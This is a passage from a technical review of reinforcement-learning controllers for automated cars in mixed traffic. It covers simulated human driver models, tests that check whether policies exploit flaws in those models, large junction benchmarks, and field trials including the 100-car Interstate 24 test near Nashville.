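ReD therefore takes the place of the automated car, and the evaluator checks whether the robotaxi did at least as well in the same conflict. Waymo does not describe using ReD to drive background traffic, but others could try, because Waymo has released research code under a non-commercial licence and says the approach could extend to everyday driving and to interactions between road users. Traffic made up only of careful, competent drivers would still lack the distracted and impatient people that a learned car has to cope with.

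Rahmani and colleagues class models based on human attention, risk perception and decision-making separately from models learned purely from data. The first kind could help most where recordings are scarce, as they are for the last seconds before a crash.

### What each kind of driver can represent

| Simulated driver | Reaction to the learned car | Variety | Rare events | Traffic unlike the recording |
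|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated formula | Yes, by a fixed rule | Through different parameters | If the researcher adds them | Runs anywhere, with uncertain accuracy |
| Log replay | None | As recorded | Only those recorded | No |
| Imitation or generative model | Yes, as people reacted in the data | High | Few examples to learn from | Less reliable the further it gets from the data |
| Self-play | Yes | Depends on rewards and training | Many near-crashes, though not necessarily human ones | Can practise in it, but may not behave like people |

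All of these methods have the most difficulty with behaviour that people adopt because automated cars are on the road. If drivers learn that a certain kind of car always leaves a large gap, they may begin to cut into it routinely. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain no examples of this. A formula can include it only as an assumption, and self-play can produce it only if the reward makes cutting in worthwhile.

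Lichtlé and colleagues' combination is a good, simple choice for wave smoothing, provided that the simulated followers amplify disturbances realistically. When the learned vehicle has to merge or cross a junction, the other drivers must react to it, so replay can't be the only background traffic. Combining several kinds of background traffic, as *DriveZero* does, at least makes it harder for a policy to exploit the habits of any one kind.

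### Learned drivers inside SUMO

Researchers have connected learned drivers to SUMO, but usually for small areas. SMARTS has done so since 2020, with social agents that take over from SUMO's drivers inside a limited area called a bubble. In 2026, Ranjan and colleagues used a network called Enactor to drive every vehicle at a simulated junction in Gainesville, Florida, for 4,000 seconds. SUMO controlled the signals, introduced new cars and drove each one for its first few steps. About 1,000 cars passed through, with roughly seven present at a time.

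Enactor learned from six hours of traffic generated by SUMO, so in this experiment it imitated SUMO's own drivers. Ranjan and colleagues chose SUMO traffic so they could compare long runs with a known original.

| Measure at the first junction | SUMO's drivers | Enactor | Enactor without the leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 28.2 s | 28.8 s | 27.2 s |
| Red-light violations | 0 | 5 | 199 |
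| Less than 1 s from a collision | 32 | 366 | 577 |

The averages matched closely, but dangerous approaches were eleven times as common as in SUMO, and nearly thirteen times as common at a second junction. A learned car trained in this traffic would meet hazards that neither SUMO nor any real driver had produced. Cars also ran red lights because they braked for the light but stopped too late. Adding the position of the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead as an input removed nearly all of these violations.

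The researchers also trained the network on an hour of video from a real junction, but they tested this version only on predictions of up to ten seconds and did not run the resulting drivers in SUMO. *CityFlowER* (2024) instead trains networks on SUMO's output and uses them in CityFlow, another traffic simulator. Neither study shows that drivers learned from real recordings can drive in a SUMO road network for hours.

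The computing time is also uncertain, since Ranjan and colleagues report no running times. A rough calculation shows why this matters for reinforcement learning. Training on the ring took six million steps, which with 21 human drivers makes 126 million driver decisions. If a neural network took one millisecond per decision, these alone would take 35 hours, while Wu and colleagues' whole training took about six hours. Processing all the drivers together on a graphics processor would reduce the time, and so would confining the learned drivers to bubbles, as in SMARTS.

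## Testing whether a policy depends on flaws in the driver model

Researchers can check whether a policy relies on unrealistic simulated drivers by changing those drivers after training and running the same policy again.

### How a policy comes to exploit simulated drivers

Suppose a learned car has to merge. Pushing in early earns 4 points more than waiting for a gap, and a crash loses 50 points (both numbers are invented). If the simulated driver behind always brakes in time, pushing in always earns the extra 4 points, and training moves its probability towards 100%. If one real driver in ten failed to brake in time, pushing in would earn 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1.4 points on average compared with waiting, so the car should wait. Waiting is better whenever more than about 7.4% of drivers fail to brake in time. The policy can't learn whether real drivers fail more often than that, because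 the simulated drivers never do.

A learned car can exploit the driver model without looking reckless, for example by holding back traffic that has no way to overtake. In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, a flashing turn signal slowed the next lane. Diagrams that plot every car's position and the signal over time show this, but nobody could have guessed it from the average speed.

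A poorly chosen reward makes a policy more likely to exploit flaws in the driver model. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, studied systems that advise a human driver what speed to hold so that a jam dissolves. Earlier work rewarded the system only for the advised car's speed. Hasan and colleagues point out that this leads to tailgating unless the designer caps the advised speed close to the best speed for that road. The earlier work also assumed that drivers follow every instruction exactly, so its policies could rely on perfect obedience from the driver of the advised car.

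### One second of reaction time

Suppose a learned car at 15 m/s cuts in 12 m ahead of a driver at 25 m/s, so the gap starts shrinking at 10 m/s. If the driver immediately brakes at 9 m/s², SUMO's emergency limit for passenger cars, the gap shrinks by 10²/(2 × 9) = 5.6 m before the speeds match, leaving 6.4 m. At SUMO's normal limit of 4.5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 11.1 m, so the driver still avoids a crash.

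A person takes time to react, and during each second of delay the gap shrinks by another 10 m.

| Reaction time | Closed before braking | Needed while braking at 9 m/s² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 5.6 m | 6.4 m to spare |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 5.6 m | 1.4 m to spare |
| 1 s | 10 m | 5.6 m | Crash at a speed difference of 8 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 5.6 m | Crash at 10 m/s, before the driver brakes |

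The longest reaction delay that avoids a crash is 0.64 s. The same manoeuvre is harmless in a simulation without delays but causes a 29 km/h impact if the driver takes one second to react.

SUMO's action step would understate the danger. With an action step of one second, the simulated driver waits between zero and one second before braking, and the wait exceeds 0.64 s in about 36% of cases. The simulated drivers would therefore crash in about a third of these cut-ins, while drivers who always wait a full second would crash in all of them.

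The learned car could make the manoeuvre safer by speeding up. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² from the moment it cuts in, a driver with a one-second delay closes in by 11.9 m and just misses it. A policy trained among drivers who brake instantly has no safety reason to learn to speed up.

SUMO's lane-change checks may prevent this situation from occurring in the simulation. Under the braking-distance rule behind the Krauss model, the driver needs a gap of about 69 m here, so lane-change mode 512 would probably block the manoeuvre. Mode 256, which prevents only immediate collisions, would allow it. A policy trained in mode 512 could learn to command cut-ins constantly, including dangerous ones, because SUMO carries out only the safe ones.

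### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Cause in the simulator | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forced merges | Drivers always brake in time | Drivers behind brake hard just after the learned car merges |
| Gaps that people would fill | Drivers cannot or rarely do cut in | Gains shrink when cut-ins are possible |
| Reliance on identical followers | All drivers share one set of parameters | Gains shrink when drivers differ |
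| Gains that hold only in certain runs | Few random seeds, one level of demand | Gains vanish with new seeds or more traffic |
| Hidden crashes | SUMO overrides the learned car | Commanded and actual speeds often differ |

Forced merges can happen without a crash. Two measures are more informative than the crash count: the hardest braking by the driver behind in the five seconds after each merge, and the time to collision at the moment of the merge, which is the gap divided by the closing speed (12/10 = 1.2 s in the example). Both can be compared with the values for simulated human drivers merging at the same place.

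Unfilled gaps matter most for wave smoothing. If a learned car keeps a 20 m gap ahead and a 5 m car pulls into the middle of it, the learned car has 7.5 m left to absorb the next slowdown. Adding the cut-in model that Lichtlé and colleagues fitted to motorway data halved the fuel savings on one of their test trajectories.

An experiment's results depend on two kinds of random seed. The traffic seed determines when cars arrive and the noise in their driving, and the training seed determines the network's starting weights and early exploration. If only one training run in three succeeds, the best score makes the result look much stronger than it is. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* measures each policy in ten runs with different traffic seeds, at several traffic densities. For training seeds, it reports only that repeated training runs did not differ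 significantly.

The same paper shows how a simulator can make crashes less disruptive than they are on real roads. Its experiments use all of SUMO's safety checks. In the junction, ramp and bottleneck experiments, if two cars crash anyway, SUMO removes them and the traffic carries on, so the crash lowers the measured throughput by two cars. On a single-lane road carrying 2,000 cars an hour, a crash that blocked the lane for ten minutes would hold up more than 300.

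### A test procedure

A thorough test changes the drivers, the traffic and the safety checks separately, so that a researcher can see which change matters.

1. Train a policy among drivers that follow one model.
2. Without further training, run it among drivers that follow other models. Do the same with policies trained on those models, so that the results fill a grid.
3. Vary the time gap, maximum acceleration and speed factor one at a time, then mix several driver types in the same traffic.
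4. Switch off the learned car's safety checks and count the crashes. Then switch them on and count how often SUMO changes a command.
5. Give the other drivers a reaction delay, and let them cut in.
6. Run well-tuned simple controllers under all the same conditions.
7. Repeat everything with new seeds and several levels of demand.
8. Report throughput, crashes and the spread between runs as well as average speed.

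The parameter ranges should include values calibrated to real traffic. Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout*, calibrated SUMO's drivers for a small four-way roundabout in Milan. They measured queues and traffic flows in six ten-minute periods, then chose the parameter values that best reproduced the average and maximum queue lengths.

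| Parameter | SUMO's default | Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 2.6 m/s² | 1.76 m/s² |
| Normal braking | 4.5 m/s² | 4.29 m/s² |
| Time gap, tau | 1 s | 1.35 s |
| Interval between decisions | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Smallest time gap for entering ahead of priority traffic | 1 s | 1.78 s |

A policy trained with SUMO's defaults would learn that waiting drivers enter the roundabout when they have one second to spare, but the Milan drivers wanted nearly twice that. Several combinations of the seven fitted parameters could probably produce the same queues, so a test should cover a range around the fitted values.

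A true reaction delay takes some programming. The researcher can control the simulated human drivers from Python, as Flow does, and store the last second of traffic states. With steps of 0.1 s, each driver responds to the gap and speeds from ten steps earlier. The driver model may become unstable with this delay, so the researcher has to check how the delayed drivers behave without any learned vehicles.

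When the researcher switches off the learned car's checks, the other drivers should keep theirs, or crashes between simulated humans would count against the policy. A policy that crashes without the checks may still be useful, because a real car would have its own emergency braking.

Using the same traffic seeds for every controller makes small gains much easier to detect. Suppose average speed varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and a policy raises it by 0.2 m/s. With ten runs of the policy and ten unrelated runs of the baseline, the standard error of the difference is 0.22 m/s, which is larger than the gain. If both controllers run on the same ten seeds and the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.1 m/s, the standard error falls to 0.03 m/s.

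### A small grid

The grid below uses invented numbers for a motorway merge. Each cell gives the gain in average speed over all-human traffic, then the number of crashes per 1,000 merges. The all-human baseline uses the same driver model as the column, since average speeds differ between models even without learned cars. The extended IDM drivers have a one-second reaction delay.

| Trained or tuned on | Tested on Krauss | Tested on IDM | Tested on extended IDM |
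|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss | 14%, 1 | 6%, 9 | −3%, 31 |
| IDM | 8%, 4 | 15%, 1 | 2%, 22 |
| Extended IDM | 9%, 1 | 10%, 2 | 11%, 3 |
| Krauss and IDM | 12%, 1 | 13%, 1 | 5%, 14 |
| Simple rule, tuned on IDM | 8%, 0 | 9%, 1 | 8%, 2 |

In this example, a policy trained on the IDM gains 15% and crashes once when tested on the IDM, but gains only 2% and crashes 22 times as often among drivers with delayed reactions. A paper that tested only on the IDM would report just the first result. For the three policies trained on one model each, the average gain is 13.3% on the training model and 5.3% on the others, so more than half of the gain depends on testing with the same driver model used in training.

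The policy trained with the extended IDM has the lowest gain on its own driver model but keeps most of that gain on the others, probably because forced merges work less well when drivers react late. Training on both Krauss and the IDM also helps. The last column is the fair test of that policy because it shows the only model the policy wasn't trained on. There it gains 5%, more than the policies trained on either model alone but less than the simple rule.

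A low number in a grid can also mean that there was little to gain, for example because the drivers form no waves to smooth. The best policy trained on the column's own model roughly shows how much could be gained. In the last column, that policy gains 11%, so the Krauss policy's 3% loss is a real failure.

Some published results fill part of such a grid. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained among replayed traffic caused about four times as many collisions when copies of themselves drove the other cars. *DriveZero* tests its policies in both replayed and IDM traffic, but it also trains them in both.

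### What wider tests have found

Researchers usually test a method on a few chosen roads, and the choice of roads can change which method looks best. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem task underspecification. "Control the traffic at a junction" describes thousands of tasks, with different lanes, turns and traffic levels, but a typical study reports results for only one or a few of them.

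The researchers tested it on traffic signals, using six controllers from a published benchmark called RESCO. Four were trained by reinforcement learning, and the other two were a signal with fixed, well-tuned timings and "max pressure", a rule that doesn't involve learning. The researchers built 164 junctions based on Salt Lake City and trained a separate policy for each, so no policy ran on unfamiliar roads. They scored each controller by its average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed signal, and gave common types of junction more weight.

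Both simple controllers beat all four learned ones. On the benchmark's single junction in Ingolstadt, the learned method IPPO had scored 0.84, or 16% less delay than the untuned signal. Over the 164 junctions, it scored 1.7, or 70% more delay, and came last. The learned methods' results also varied much more from junction to junction than those of the simple controllers.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied three standard control tasks, including one in which a small drone flies through an obstacle course. Two learning algorithms did equally well on one course, but on another, one of them led by about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simplified versions of a task generally produced better scores than its other versions, which is a reason for caution about results from a single-lane ring.

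The study concerns signals and does not vary its simulated drivers, but the same problem applies to drivers. A set of IDM parameters is one of many possible sets, and a policy may happen to suit it. Training on every combination would take too much computation, so a researcher has to sample. Drawing the test conditions at random, before seeing any results, at least keeps the researcher from picking the easiest ones.

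#### Learned cars at thousands of junctions

*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar test to learned cars. The benchmark contains SUMO models of 16,334 junctions with traffic lights in ten American cities. Lanes and speed limits come from OpenStreetMap, slopes come from geological surveys, and traffic levels are based on official counts. Varying the temperature, vehicle types and share of learned cars produces about a million scenarios. The simulated human drivers follow IDM, with parameters fitted to recordings of city traffic.

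The learned cars set their accelerations to reduce the total carbon dioxide emitted by all vehicles without making journeys much longer. A driver who sees that a light will stay red can slow down early and arrive when it turns green, which also saves fuel for the cars behind. Unlike in the study of signals, each policy has to work at many junctions.

Four popular algorithms were trained and tested within the same city, with learned policies driving a third of the cars. The tests covered 282 junctions in Salt Lake City and 621 in Atlanta. All four algorithms failed at many junctions, where emissions were higher or throughput was lower than with human driving. DDPG, which estimates the value of actions and adjusts its policy to favor those with higher value, succeeded most often but was still far from reliable.

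The researchers then tried two harder tests with DDPG and PPO. In one, they left certain combinations of road features out of training. For example, a policy might train on short lanes with light traffic and long lanes with heavy traffic, then be tested on short lanes with heavy traffic. Human driving did better than the policies in almost all cases. In the other test, policies trained in Salt Lake City performed poorly in Atlanta.

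The scoring rule counts a policy's emission benefit at a junction as zero if the policy reduces throughput there, so a policy gets no credit for cutting emissions by letting fewer cars through. The rule may also exaggerate the failures somewhat, because a small chance difference between runs could lower the measured throughput of a policy that has no real effect on it. The researchers attribute some of the many zeros in their results to this rule.

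All the simulated drivers in *IntersectionZoo* follow the IDM, so the benchmark can't show what would happen if people drove by a different rule. Its default safety checks also prevent the policies from causing most crashes. The policies failed to carry over to new roads even with the same driver model, and changing the model would probably have made their task harder.

### Remedies and what they cost

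#### Randomised drivers

The simplest remedy is to draw new driver parameters for every training episode. If φ stands for the drivers' parameters, training looks for the policy weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = average over φ of [expected total reward with drivers φ]

A policy that works only with a one-second time gap then loses reward whenever φ contains longer gaps. The added computation is modest because the simulator runs the same number of cars, although learning may take more episodes.

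Caution often causes the larger loss. In the merging example, suppose 10% of simulated drivers do not yield and the learned car can't tell which ones. Its best policy is to wait every time, which gives up the 4 points it could have earned with each of the other 90%. A policy with memory can do better if drivers reveal their type beforehand, for instance by closing the gap when the learned car signals.

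Hasan and colleagues used this idea in their advisory system. A separate network estimates a trait of the driver from how they respond to advice, and the policy adjusts its advice to that trait.

Random parameters also leave the formula unchanged. A thousand IDM drivers with different time gaps all still react without delay, so the policy may become less dependent on a particular gap and still depend completely on instant braking. Randomisation therefore has to include delays and errors, and preferably more than one model. A very wide range of parameters includes drivers unlike any real ones, and the policy drives more slowly to allow for them.

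#### Planning for worse behaviour than predicted

Cheng and colleagues make the learned car more cautious when its predictions of other drivers' actions are less certain. A network predicts the probability that each nearby driver will keep going, accelerate, brake or change lanes. The method measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. It then adds up the entropies, giving closer cars more weight. During training, the method shifts probability towards the worst outcomes by at most this total before it calculates the value of a situation.

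For example, suppose one nearby driver has a 90% chance of staying in lane and a 10% chance of pulling out. The situation is worth 10 points if the driver stays and −20 if the driver pulls out, so its expected value is 7. The entropy is 0.33, which lets the method move 33 percentage points of probability from staying to pulling out. The expected value then falls to about −2.8, and the policy learns to avoid a situation that is good on average.

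The limit also stops working when predictions are very uncertain. With three equally likely actions, the entropy is 1.1, which exceeds the total probability of 1 that can be moved, so the method may assume the single worst action. In practice it tries only a sample of possible actions, which may reduce this effect.

Cheng and colleagues report better safety and comfort than earlier methods, with no loss of traffic efficiency. But their driver types may have differed very little, so it is unclear whether the method would remain efficient among more varied drivers.

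#### Adversarial drivers

A researcher can also train some of the background drivers to make the learned car fail, rewarding them when it crashes or brakes hard. This can expose weaknesses that might take years to appear in random traffic. If a policy relies on followers that always yield, an adversarial follower soon learns to close the gap.

An adversary without limits will also cause crashes that nobody could avoid. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, even a driver with no reaction time needs 5.6 m to brake. An adversary that pulls in 2 m ahead therefore causes a crash whatever the policy does, and the policy can learn only to stay far away from other cars. Limits on the adversary's acceleration, gaps and frequency of attack reduce this problem, but setting them again requires assumptions about how people drive. Training two sets of policies against each other also takes more computation and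 can be unstable.

Researchers can also use adversaries only for testing, which takes fewer resources. They keep the trained policy fixed, let the adversary search for crashes, and check whether a careful controller would have avoided each one.

#### People in driving simulators

People can react in ways no programmer thought of. Ferrarotti and colleagues connected SUMO to a driving simulator at the Polytechnic University of Milan, which has a moving cockpit and a 270-degree screen. A person drives one car through a simulated roundabout, and SUMO moves all the others. The driving simulator sends SUMO the position of the person's car. The two programs share the same road network and run in real time with a delay of about 5 milliseconds.

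Before the human tests, the researchers trained a policy in SUMO with PPO and measured how long 1,540 cars took to cross the roundabout during one hour of traffic.

| Share of learned cars | Learned cars | Simulated human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 17.94 s |
| 20% | 17.02 s | 17.17 s |
| 50% | 16.58 s | 16.99 s |
| 80% | 15.98 s | 16.63 s |
| 100% | 15.31 s | – |

The human-driven cars also gained, by up to 8.5%. The paper reports emission reductions of up to 39%, but it calculates those percentages from scores, not grams of pollution. Each score places a vehicle on a scale from the cleanest to the dirtiest vehicle in the same simulation, so a single very dirty car would improve the other vehicles' scores without reducing their emissions.

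Ten people aged 22 to 33 then drove in the cockpit with 20% and with 80% learned cars. Eight thought the traffic with 80% was safer, and seven preferred it overall. Five found it smoother, four found the traffic with 20% smoother, and one noticed no difference. If all ten had chosen at random, a split of 8 to 2 or wider would have occurred about 11% of the time, so the result on safety is only suggestive.

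The published results of the human test are opinions. They don't include the gaps people accepted or how quickly they braked for a learned car, which a driver model needs. The same equipment could record both. A researcher could then test whether people yield to the policy as often as SUMO's drivers do.

Hasan and colleagues tested their advisory system with 16 people in a driving simulator. Each person drove the car that the policy was advising, so the test measured how well people followed advice, not how surrounding drivers reacted. The new policies improved on earlier ones by up to 40% on a measure that combines speed and steadiness, compared with at most 20% with simulated drivers. People had trouble following the earlier policies' abrupt instructions, which a perfectly obedient simulated driver would have carried out easily.

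The main drawback is the time it takes. Sixteen people who each drive for an hour produce 16 hours of experience, and the learned car on the ring road needed 167 hours. Driving simulators are therefore much better suited to testing a finished policy or measuring human reactions than to training. People may also take more risks in a simulator than on a road, because a crash can't hurt them.

### How people change their driving near automated cars

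People can change how they drive when they meet an automated car, so deploying a policy can make drivers behave differently from the simulated ones it was trained with. The remedies so far don't account for this, because they measure human behaviour once and then simulate it.

Experiments have found that people drive differently around automated cars, sometimes less cautiously and sometimes more steadily. In a field test summarised by Ferrarotti and colleagues, 18 people accepted smaller gaps when they could recognise the other car as automated, and moved back in closer to its front after overtaking it. In a driving simulator, the gaps that 95 people accepted at a T-junction depended on whether they could recognise automated cars and on how those cars drove. In another field experiment, nine drivers drove more steadily behind an automated car than behind a human driver, which would reduce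 traffic waves and fuel use.

Personality also seems to affect how people behave towards automated cars. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, sorted 36 drivers into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups and showed them traffic situations in an online experiment. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious about automated cars than about human drivers and were more likely to choose aggressive behaviour towards them. These choices were questionnaire answers, which are weaker evidence than behaviour on the road.

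*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* describes a driving-simulator experiment designed to separate people's responses to an automated car's appearance from their responses to the way it drives. Participants follow a car that looks either automated or ordinary and drives in either an automated or a human style. If people drive differently because of the car's appearance, a manufacturer could reduce the effect by making its cars less recognisable. If they are responding to its driving style, every new policy may change how they drive, and the driver model needs updating along with the policy.

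Crash records are somewhat reassuring. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often and ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. The comparison covers crashes serious enough to report to the police, and the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which Waymo incidents qualified.

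Getting rear-ended can account for a large share of an automated car's crashes simply because the car causes few crashes itself. Zhou and colleagues had blamed the large share on excessive caution. If human drivers rear-end others about as often as they get rear-ended, the new rates imply that a Waymo car gets rear-ended nearly seven times as often as it rear-ends someone else. Yet it still gets rear-ended less often than a human-driven car.

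Cut-ins and short gaps can become more common even when crash rates fall, because most of them end without a crash. They could still remove much of the benefit of a policy that smooths traffic waves. To test for this in SUMO, a researcher can make drivers accept smaller gaps when the car behind the gap is a learned one. The control program has to identify the learned cars and change other drivers' lane-change settings as those drivers approach them. By reducing the accepted gap in steps, for example by 10%, 25% and 50%, the researcher can find how much people would have to adapt before the policy lost its advantage over a simple controller.

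## Moving a trained policy onto real roads

A policy usually performs differently outside the simulator because real drivers don't follow the simulator's formulas, sensors miss things, and a real car takes time to carry out a command. This difference is called the transfer gap. Most physical tests cover only part of the problem. A ring test in Arizona had real drivers but no learned policy, and tests in a scale-model city had learned policies but no real drivers. The 2022 test on Interstate 24 near Nashville included both real drivers and a learned policy.

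### One automated car among 20 drivers

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui et al., 2017) repeated Sugiyama's experiment on a 260 m ring with 21 or 22 cars. In one car, a computer could take over the accelerator and brake while a person steered. The researchers told the other drivers to follow the car ahead without tailgating and to concentrate on catching up if a gap opened. These instructions kept the drivers from smoothing the traffic themselves, but may also have encouraged waves.

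In each of three runs, the researchers let a wave develop before they began to control the car. The first run used the FollowerStopper. In the second, a trained driver imitated that controller by holding a speed that an observer had calculated. The third used PI with Saturation. Wu and colleagues later compared both controllers with their networks. The table compares traffic during a wave with traffic during the best period under control.

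| Control | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Hard braking, events per car per km | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | +14.1% |
| Trained driver | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | +9.8% |
| PI with Saturation | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | −2.5% |

These fuel figures come from devices plugged into the cars, so they are more direct than the modelled figures in most later work. The 42.5% saving in the first run is still uncertain, because the period with a wave lasted only 47 seconds. After the researchers switched the controller off, a wave returned, but average fuel use over the rest of the run was only 17.4 litres. The saving compared with that later period is 19%, which is probably too low because the wave was still growing for part of that time. For the trained driver, the saving is about 21% or 22% with either period as the baseline.

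The target speed mattered as much as it did in simulation. The FollowerStopper worked best at 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s the car was faster than the traffic, so it had to keep slowing down, and a wave formed again.

Both controllers were designed by hand and tuned in simulation and road tests. The experiment therefore supports the idea that one car can damp a wave among real drivers, but it provides no evidence about learning. Each method was also run only once.

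The ring also provides a check on the simulated drivers. The 21 cars in the first run took up about 106 m, which left 7.3 m per gap. At that spacing, IDM drivers with Wu and colleagues' parameters would drive at a steady 5.3 m/s. The real traffic averaged about 7.2 m/s in its best period, so people followed at much shorter time gaps than the simulated drivers would. A policy that aimed for 5.3 m/s would have slowed the real traffic.

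### Learned policies in a model city

*Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) tested learned policies at a roundabout in the University of Delaware's scaled smart city, where computers drive model cars. The researchers trained the policies in Flow and transferred them without further training. One car running a learned policy slowed down as it approached from the west, let a queue from the north enter the roundabout, then sped up.

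The researchers trained one policy with random noise added to its observations and actions, and another without noise. The policy trained with noise reduced average travel time by 5% and the longest travel time by 22%. It also performed much better in the model city than the noise-free policy. Without noise, a policy is trained only on the exact situations that the simulator produces, which the model city's sensors and motors may never reproduce. Noise widens the range of training situations, making it more likely to include the real ones, and trains the policy not to react to every small change in a measurement. The experiment did not establish whether both the observations and the actions needed noise.

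A follow-up, *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019), replaced the random noise with an adversary, a second policy that altered the learned cars' inputs and outputs during training to lower their reward. The adversary therefore concentrated on the most harmful errors, whereas many of the errors introduced by random noise are harmless. Policies trained this way transferred considerably better than those trained with random noise.

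Noise and adversaries of this kind prepare a policy for faulty measurements and imprecise control, but not for a person who refuses to yield. A model city can't be used to test for that, because computers drive its cars.

#### When the car itself changes

A policy can also fail because the real car responds differently from the simulated one. If a driver and passengers add 300 kg to a 1,500 kg car, the same force produces 17% less acceleration. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) studies policies that adapt to such differences. One of its tasks varies the car's mass, air resistance, engine strength, engine response and tyre grip. The learned car is third in a line and must damp speed changes that begin with the first car. The policy commands throttle and brake directly, so no lower-level controller compensates for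 these differences.

The first car follows speed profiles from the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard test cycles. This gives every policy the same disturbance, but the cycles were not designed to reproduce the traffic waves on a particular motorway. The task also does not show how real drivers would respond to the learned car.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, led by four American universities, sent 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour near Nashville. The fleet included Nissan Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s, and a learned controller ran on the Rogues. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes that controller, and *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole system. *Design, Preparation,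 and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* introduces the set of articles that *IEEE Control Systems* published about the test in 2025.

The researchers had already driven four learned cars on the same motorway. In that work, Vinitsky passed the network's output through a FollowerStopper as a safety check. They then replayed the recorded motion of the lead vehicles in the simulator and found that the learned cars behaved much as they had on the road. This was a useful check of the car, its sensors and its software, but it could not show how much the drivers behind had benefited.

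#### From acceleration to cruise-control settings

The policy that Lichtlé and colleagues trained on recorded I-24 traffic chose accelerations, but the Nissans ran a different policy. It operated the car's adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap behind the car ahead. The researchers could install this version on nearly 100 cars, but they could control acceleration directly on only a few.

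The policy outputs a cruise-control speed and a gap setting of one, two or three bars, which correspond to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. At 30 mph, three bars give a gap of about 27 m. The policy can open a larger gap by setting a speed below the leader's. If the leader drives at 40 mph and the policy sets 35 mph, the gap grows by about 22 m in ten seconds.

The policy receives the vehicle's own speed, the current settings, a recommended speed, some recent history and a signal showing whether there is a car within about 80 m. It does not receive the distance to the car ahead or that car's speed. The cruise control still uses the distance, so the car can follow safely.

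Jang and colleagues changed the reward several times before arriving at this version. The first reward only penalized fuel use and acceleration. The simulated cars learned to leave very large gaps and to crash, because a crash ended the penalties. Adding a constant reward for each step did not stop the crashes. They stopped in the third version, which also counted the fuel used by 24 following cars and looked further ahead. The cars then kept the largest gap allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for the gap.

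The final controller uses one network for speeds below 60 mph and another for higher speeds. The table shows its results in simulations where 4% of the cars are learned vehicles. Where the table gives two fuel figures, each is for a different version of the program that recommends speeds.

| Simulated traffic | All human, miles per gallon | With learned cars | Fuel saved per mile | Average speed |
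|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | 3% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go waves | 37.9 | 46.0 or 49.2 | 17% or 23% | −2% |
| Free flow | 36.9 | 36.8 | None | No real change |

The second network was necessary because the low-speed network drove far too slowly in free-flowing traffic. It saved 25% to 29% of the fuel but cut the average speed from 72 mph to about 50 mph.

The team also tested Microaccel, a family of controllers that did not use reinforcement learning, and found that learning was not clearly better. At the bottleneck, the best Microaccel controller saved about 5%, more than the controller that went on the road. In stop-and-go waves, the best saved 15%, somewhat less than the learned controller.

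#### The speed planner

In Lichtlé and colleagues' simulations, a central program called the speed planner supplied the target speeds. In the road test, the planner combined the commercial traffic data with reports that the test cars sent every second, then sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. The commercial data gave an average speed across all lanes, while each test car reported the speed in its own lane.

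The commercial data was usually three minutes old, but the delay could reach ten minutes, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite, long enough for a wave to travel more than 3 km. The planner therefore had to estimate where the traffic had moved since the measurements, and the cars' own reports helped correct the estimate.

This arrangement let the researchers change the planner or the controller separately and use one morning's results to choose what to run the next day. That was practical for engineering, but it meant the mornings were not repeated trials of one fixed system.

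#### What ran on which day

| Day | Main group of Nissans | Smaller test group | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 November | More than 80 with ordinary cruise control | 5 learned | Delayed response to commands, planner sent default values |
| Tuesday 15 November | None, because of bad weather | 8 learned | None listed |
| Wednesday 16 November | More than 80 learned | 10 learned | Planner offline for about 10 minutes, some errors in detecting direction |
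| Thursday 17 November | More than 80 learned | 10 learned | Planner answered slowly or not at all |
| Friday 18 November | 100 learned | None | None listed |

Jang and colleagues report 100 Nissans for Friday, but Lee and colleagues describe a 100-car fleet that included the other two makes, so the exact number of learned cars is unclear.

The cars drove loops on two routes, mostly between 6:30 and 9:30 in the morning. The learned controller was meant to work only westbound, towards Nashville, where the morning queues form. The first version of the software judged a car's direction by whether its latitude was increasing. When a car stood still in a queue, small GPS errors could make it appear to be going the other way. The final version compared the car's ten most recent positions with a map of the westbound road and took the majority result.

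Another fault appeared on Monday, when the cruise-control speed defaulted to 59 mph in cars that had stopped. The team had new limits in place by the next day.

#### Safety limits and drivers

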